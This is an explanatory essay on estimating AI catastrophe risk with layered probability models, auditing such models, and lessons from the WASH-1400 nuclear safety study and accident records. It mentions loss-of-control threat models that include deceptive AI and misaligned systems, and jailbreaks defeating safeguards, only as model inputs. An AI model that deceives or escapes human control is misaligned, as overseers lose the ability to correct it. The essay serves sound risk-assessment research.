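A philosophical debate in 2025 considered models that list the ways humanity could survive AI instead of the ways it could be destroyed. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways to survive. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals may keep it from destroying us, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers of protection fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier layers having failed.

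Cappelen and colleagues show how much the estimated risk depends on each layer's chance of working. If that chance is 90% for every layer, the probability of destruction is 0.01%. At 50% it is 6.25%, and at 10% it is 66%. They consider 90% unreasonably confident and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Their estimate covers a few thousand years, and any layer is less likely to hold for that long.

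Two figures in their preprint need correcting. It gives a range of roughly 24% to 81% for the chance of destruction if each layer has between a 5% and 25% chance of working, but the lower figure should be 32%, the chance that four layers all fail when each fails 75% of the time. It also states that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. Their chances of survival are 34% and 99.99% respectively, which differ by a factor of about three.

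Dung (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objects that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For example, many powerful, misaligned AI systems might prevent one another from destroying humanity, even if people controlled none of them. Omitting a survival story makes the estimated risk too high, so the method gives an upper bound. An argument like Carlsmith's covers only one way humanity could be destroyed, so it gives a lower bound. Dung recommends using both.

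Dung argues that adding a fifth layer called "all other ways to survive" would not solve the problem, although it would make the list complete by definition. Nobody can estimate the probability of a group of scenarios without some idea of what is in it. Broadening an existing layer doesn't help either if the person estimating it never thinks of the added scenarios. The same objection applies to the "other" term in a model of catastrophes, which is a good reason to base that term on a count of past surprises where one exists.

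In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away. Something else might keep him at home, but it probably won't. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people know from experience why friends miss parties but have never seen a civilisation survive superhuman AI. Cappelen and colleagues may still be right about the size of the error. They are willing to add a fifth layer for many competing AI systems. If that layer had a 20% chance of working when the other four had failed, it would lower the 6.25% estimate to 5%.

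Dung's two bounds can also be checked against each other, because if the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of them is wrong. For example, if both use the same definition of catastrophe, Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% by 2070 is incompatible with a 50% chance for each of the four layers, which gives about 6%. The results are bounds only if the probabilities used to calculate them are right, so finding them consistent proves little.

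A model's structure also includes its definition of the outcome. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Kate Vredenburgh raises the possibility that humanity survives but lives very badly for a long time, and distinguishes sudden catastrophes from those that build up slowly. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their long time horizon covers slow extinction, but concede that their definition leaves out lasting misery. A model built around a single event above a threshold, like the four-stage example, likewise leaves out harm that accumulates in small steps.

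### A loss-of-control estimate with a narrow interval

A narrow interval can be misleading when only the model's inputs vary. For example, a June 2026 preprint estimates a 12.8% probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. Its model has six threats, such as deceptive AI and deliberate misuse, each with a starting probability and two or three barriers. The model multiplies each starting probability by the chance that all of that threat's barriers fail, then adds the six results.

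The interval is narrow mainly because the simulation draws every input independently, so high and low values tend to cancel in the sum. When the researchers moved all six starting probabilities together to their low or high ends, the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%. The preprint still treats the narrow interval as a sign of robustness, but only under its own assumptions.

Changing the tree also moves the result. The table uses the preprint's published central values, which give 12.4% without a simulation.

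| Structure of the tree | Probability of losing control |
|---|---|
| As published | 12.4% |
| Threats independent instead of mutually exclusive | 11.8% |
| A third barrier against misuse, which fails half the time | 11.2% |
| Value lock-in counted as part of deceptive alignment | 11.0% |
| No "scalable alignment" barrier against any threat | 19.5% |

The preprint describes value lock-in as a subset of alignment failures, so merging it with another threat is reasonable. Merging them lowers the estimate by about the distance from the simulated median to the bottom of the interval. Removing the alignment barrier has a much larger effect, and is also plausible, because nobody yet knows whether alignment techniques will work on very capable systems.

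The preprint also reports that its result agrees with expert estimates. This agreement is weak support because many of the inputs came from the same experts, including Carlsmith, and the preprint inferred others where it found no direct figure.

Its severity score also has a structural problem. The abstract gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, "conditional on the top event" (loss of control), and suggests that mitigation would usually be effective. But the formula in the methods section multiplies by the probability of losing control, and the score is low mostly because that probability is about one in eight. Without that factor, the score is about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because the tree adds the severities of six consequences that can occur together.

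## Checking a finished analysis

The loss-of-control estimate above implied a severity of about 14 on a scale that stops at 10, an error that a reviewer can find without knowing anything about AI. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers build the risk models and independent experts audit them before a regulator compares the results with its limits. The table lists what an auditor should ask for and the faults that could occur in the four-stage example, whose numbers are all illustrative.

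| Ask for | What a fault looks like (illustrative example) |
|---|---|
| The code, the random seed and the stored rows | The four inputs in a row do not multiply to the stored result |
| The mean and the median, both labelled | The "mean" is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, the product of the medians |
| The running mean as the number of runs grows | It is still jumping at the last run |
| The highest value of each probability | Some exceed 1, or many equal exactly 1 |
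| The correlation between every pair of inputs | All are near zero, though the text mentions shared errors |
| The result at each level of AI capability, using the same draws | The risk falls as capability rises, and nobody can explain why |
| The frequency of each intermediate event | Last year's incidents far exceed it |

The code should reproduce the published figures exactly when run with the analysts' random seed. A new seed will typically change the mean of 10,000 runs by several percent because of simulation error, but a much larger change indicates that the mean is unstable. In the example, one run in 100,000, on average, draws a rate of at least 0.55 catastrophes a year. A single draw of 0.55 raises the mean of 10,000 runs by 7%, so a plot of the running mean jumps at very high draws and drifts down between them. If the jumps do not shrink as runs accumulate, the reviewer should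 ask which input causes them and whether any expert believes the values it takes in those runs.

Setting sampled probabilities above 1 to 1 can hide a badly chosen distribution. If the safeguards' median failure rate in the example were 50%, with the same spread, a fifth of the draws would be set to 1.

Lost uncertainty is harder to notice. The product of independent lognormal inputs spans at least as large a factor as the widest input. In the example, attempts alone span a factor of 100. If a report gave a factor of 20 for the result, the analysts would have dropped some uncertainty or assumed that errors offset each other. Offsetting errors would appear as negative correlations in the stored rows. With 10,000 rows, chance alone rarely produces a correlation larger than 0.02 in either direction.

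A model's risk estimate can fall as AI becomes more capable for a real reason, such as defenders using the AI too, or only because experts gave narrower ranges for the more capable AI, as probably happened in SaferAI's cyber models. A reviewer should compare each input's median and mean at every capability level. If the medians rise while the means fall, the narrower ranges are the likely cause.

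Nobody can check the example's final figure against experience, but a developer can count the serious attempts that get past the safeguards each year. The example's first two inputs together imply a yearly rate of such attempts with a median of 0.05 and a 95th percentile of 0.73. Suppose the developer's records show three last year. Even at a rate of 0.73, the chance of three or more in one year would be only 4%, so at least one of the two inputs is probably too low. SaferAI says it has not yet compared its cyber models with incident data.

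### What reviewers found in WASH-1400

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) is a good test of what a review can find. About 60 people under Norman Rasmussen of MIT spent three years and $4 million on it. They drew event trees, which start with a failure such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. For each system they drew a fault tree, which works backwards from the system's failure to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. They took the numbers from failure records and engineers' judgement, and estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty factor of 5 in either direction. They thought they were unlikely to have overlooked an accident that would change the total significantly.

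The report had a hostile reception, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but the error bounds "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, because they found mistakes in both directions. Lewis agreed in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

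The clearest mistake was in estimating the chance that three neighbouring control rods all fail to enter the reactor. One rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. If rods fail independently, three fail together with probability 10⁻¹². If 1% of single failures involve all the rods, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The study treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues thought the lower bound absurd and saw no reason to put the answer midway on a log scale. The arithmetic mean of the bounds is 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times the study's figure. The bounds differ by a factor of a million, but the study did not carry that uncertainty into its final range.

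The study had other faults of the kind the table describes. It reported medians, and some readers took them for means. If the factor of 5 marks a 90% interval around a median of 1 in 20,000, the mean is about 1 in 12,400. The team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences between designs. They also "smoothed" the probabilities of different sizes of radioactive release by adding 10% of the probability of neighbouring categories to each category. For the rarest categories, this addition made up most of the total. The smoothing raised the estimated risk, but Lewis and colleagues still called it "plain wrong" and remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

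The review of WASH-1400 took a year, partly because the report's calculations were so hard to trace. Lewis and colleagues considered peer review the only known way to assure the quality of such work, and thought the report's obscurity had severely hampered it. An AI developer that publishes a risk estimate without its code and stored rows makes review harder in the same way.

In January 1979 the NRC accepted the Lewis report's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. But it supported wider use of the method and let its staff use the results to compare accident sequences or designs. It also ordered that the Lewis report be attached to all future copies of the study.

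About ten weeks later, in March 1979, a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. WASH-1400 had named small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this. WASH-1400's ranking of causes was therefore useful even though its estimate of total risk was in doubt.

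The accident is weaker evidence about the total. US reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years. Over 500 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year gives a 2.5% chance of at least one melt, and the top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, gives 12%. One accident was a reason to suspect that the estimate was low, but was not enough to determine by how much.

### Predictions against the accident record

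The record is now much longer. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts core damage at eight commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years through 2012. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), an NRC staff report, collects other estimates, which depend heavily on what the analyst counts.

| What the analyst counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Core damage per reactor-year |
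|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial reactors worldwide | 8 | 15,247 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All reactors ever connected to a grid | 11 | 14,400 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Boiling-water reactors with Mark I or II containment | 3 | 1,900 | 2 × 10⁻³ |

Raju's count is about ten times the 0.76 accidents we would expect in that many reactor-years at WASH-1400's central estimate of 1 in 20,000. At the top of the study's range we would expect 3.8, and the chance of eight or more would still be only 4%. This supports the Lewis group's view that the range was too narrow. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because WASH-1400 covered only two types of American water-cooled reactor, and Chernobyl and the two damaged French reactors were of other types. Siu and colleagues cite one estimate for inland US reactors of 1 × 10⁻⁴, only twice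 the WASH-1400 figure. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, had also replied to the Lewis group. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that WASH-1400 was probably pessimistic and that, if it was too optimistic, it was so by a factor of less than 4.

Raju himself challenges the accident rates that manufacturers give for newer designs, between 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 7 × 10⁻⁷. He starts by treating all accident rates as equally likely, then updates on the accident record. Even when he counts Fukushima as a single accident, the probability that the true rate is 10⁻⁷ or lower is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. He reports that the conclusion still holds if safety has improved exponentially over time.

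Siu and colleagues object that such statistics treat all reactors as interchangeable. Risk estimates from current models of US plants alone differ by more than a factor of ten, and designs, sites and regulators vary even more across the world. This variation is a good reason not to apply the world average to a particular plant, but it does not justify the manufacturers' figures, which require a design to be several hundred times safer than the historical average. However, none of the eight accidents happened at the two newest designs Raju discusses, so the record is consistent with those designs being much safer. Raju's tiny probability therefore depends on a judgement about how much safety can have changed between designs.

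Checks on the parts of these models have gone better. Siu and colleagues report that component failure rates in the risk models generally agree with operating experience, as do failure rates for four of the five types of whole system compared (data for the fifth were too limited). Early experts had overestimated how often accidents would start. A model's overall estimate can still be wrong when the estimates for its parts are all accurate, as Raju shows with Fukushima's 13 backup generators. If each has a 10% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance that 12 fail together is about 10⁻¹¹, yet the tsunami disabled 12 at once. A reviewer of an AI risk model should therefore also look for data on joint failures, such as how often a jailbreak that defeats one safeguard also defeats the next.

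### Asking for the total instead

Some critics doubt that the chain is worth building. In a public exchange about SaferAI's cyber models, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger suggested showing experts the AI model and asking them to estimate the yearly damage directly. He expected this to be more accurate than asking how likely an attacker is to complete each step with an AI that can solve a given benchmark task, and then multiplying the estimates.

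Roger's main reason is that the chain leaves out considerations that could each change the answer greatly. If attacks become very profitable, their number may soar. If losses mount, defenders will spend more, governments may intervene, and the easiest targets will already have been hit. AI also helps defenders find holes in their own software. Unlike a fixed formula, an expert who estimates the total can allow for all of this. Roger would still ask the experts to explain their reasoning, with explicit models if they like, and would use data on narrow questions as evidence for the overall judgement.

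Researchers at SaferAI replied that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. Experts often interpret even a narrow question differently, and they might each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. The chain also shows which step the risk comes from, which helps in choosing a safeguard. The researchers conceded that multiplying the answers might lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain. They had not compared the chain with direct estimates because they lacked the time and the money to pay experts. They would like to use direct estimates to find out where the chain is unrealistic.

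Roger thought that experts' easy agreement on narrow questions was a poor reason to prefer such questions. If experts agree on every step but not on the total, Roger argued, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the formula themselves. SaferAI replied that the experts may be imagining different scenarios. Either explanation could be true, and asking each expert to estimate both the steps and the total, as Froolow's survey did, would help show which.

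The Lewis group noted that betting odds predict horse races well because the people who set them have seen many races. Nobody had seen a core melt in a commercial reactor, so WASH-1400 used expert judgement only for individual steps, many of them familiar to engineers. By that reasoning, direct estimates are most promising for ordinary cyber losses, which experts see every year, and least promising for catastrophes.

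### Experiments on splitting a judgement

SaferAI pointed to three studies from 1988 to 1996 that a standard textbook cites as evidence that splitting a question into parts improves the answers. It added that the studies are old and may not apply to its kind of model.

In 1994, Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong published a test of whether people estimate a quantity more accurately by splitting it into parts and multiplying their estimates of the parts, as in a risk model. They collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems. Splitting a problem improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and uncertain, but otherwise often reduced it. They also reanalysed two earlier studies, in which splitting had helped on nine problems with extreme, uncertain quantities but not on the other six.

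Yearly cyber losses are large and uncertain, so these results favour SaferAI. But they show only that people can estimate the parts of a suitable formula better than the whole. Roger objects that the formula for cyber losses omits things that matter, and an experiment with a sound formula cannot test that.

### A test on yearly cyber losses

To compare direct estimates with estimates built up from separate steps, organisers could use losses that will be published anyway, such as the yearly totals that US victims report to the FBI for each type of cyber crime. The organisers would first fix the categories and the formula, then assign experts at random to two groups. One group would give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for next year's total in each category. The other would give the same percentiles for the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the loss per success,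 which the organisers would combine by simulation. Both groups should read the same evidence and spend the same time on it, because otherwise the test would partly measure effort. This would make the direct estimates more careful than usual. (SaferAI needed eight weeks and about $10,000 to elicit one scenario from human experts.) The comparison should also include a simple projection of past losses, because a method that cannot beat it adds little.

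The error of each median would be |ln(forecast/actual)|, so forecasts of $1 billion and $4 billion would be equally wrong if the actual figure were $2 billion. The organisers should also score the whole distributions, since a method could produce good medians but intervals that are far too narrow.

A single year of comparisons would be weak evidence of which method is better. With 50 independent comparisons, a method that is no better than its rival has less than a 2% chance of being closer to the outcome in 33 or more. A method with a 70% chance of being closer in each comparison would reach 33 about 78% of the time. With 20 comparisons, the equivalent threshold is 15, and the better method would reach it only 42% of the time. Ten categories over five years would provide 50 comparisons, but losses in the same year are partly correlated, so the test would need more than 50.

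If the chain failed, the organisers could also find out why. At the end of each year, they would put the actual numbers of attackers, attempts and successes into the formula, as far as records allow. If the formula gave roughly the reported losses, the error came from the experts' inputs. If the result was still far off, the formula had left out something important, as Roger expects.
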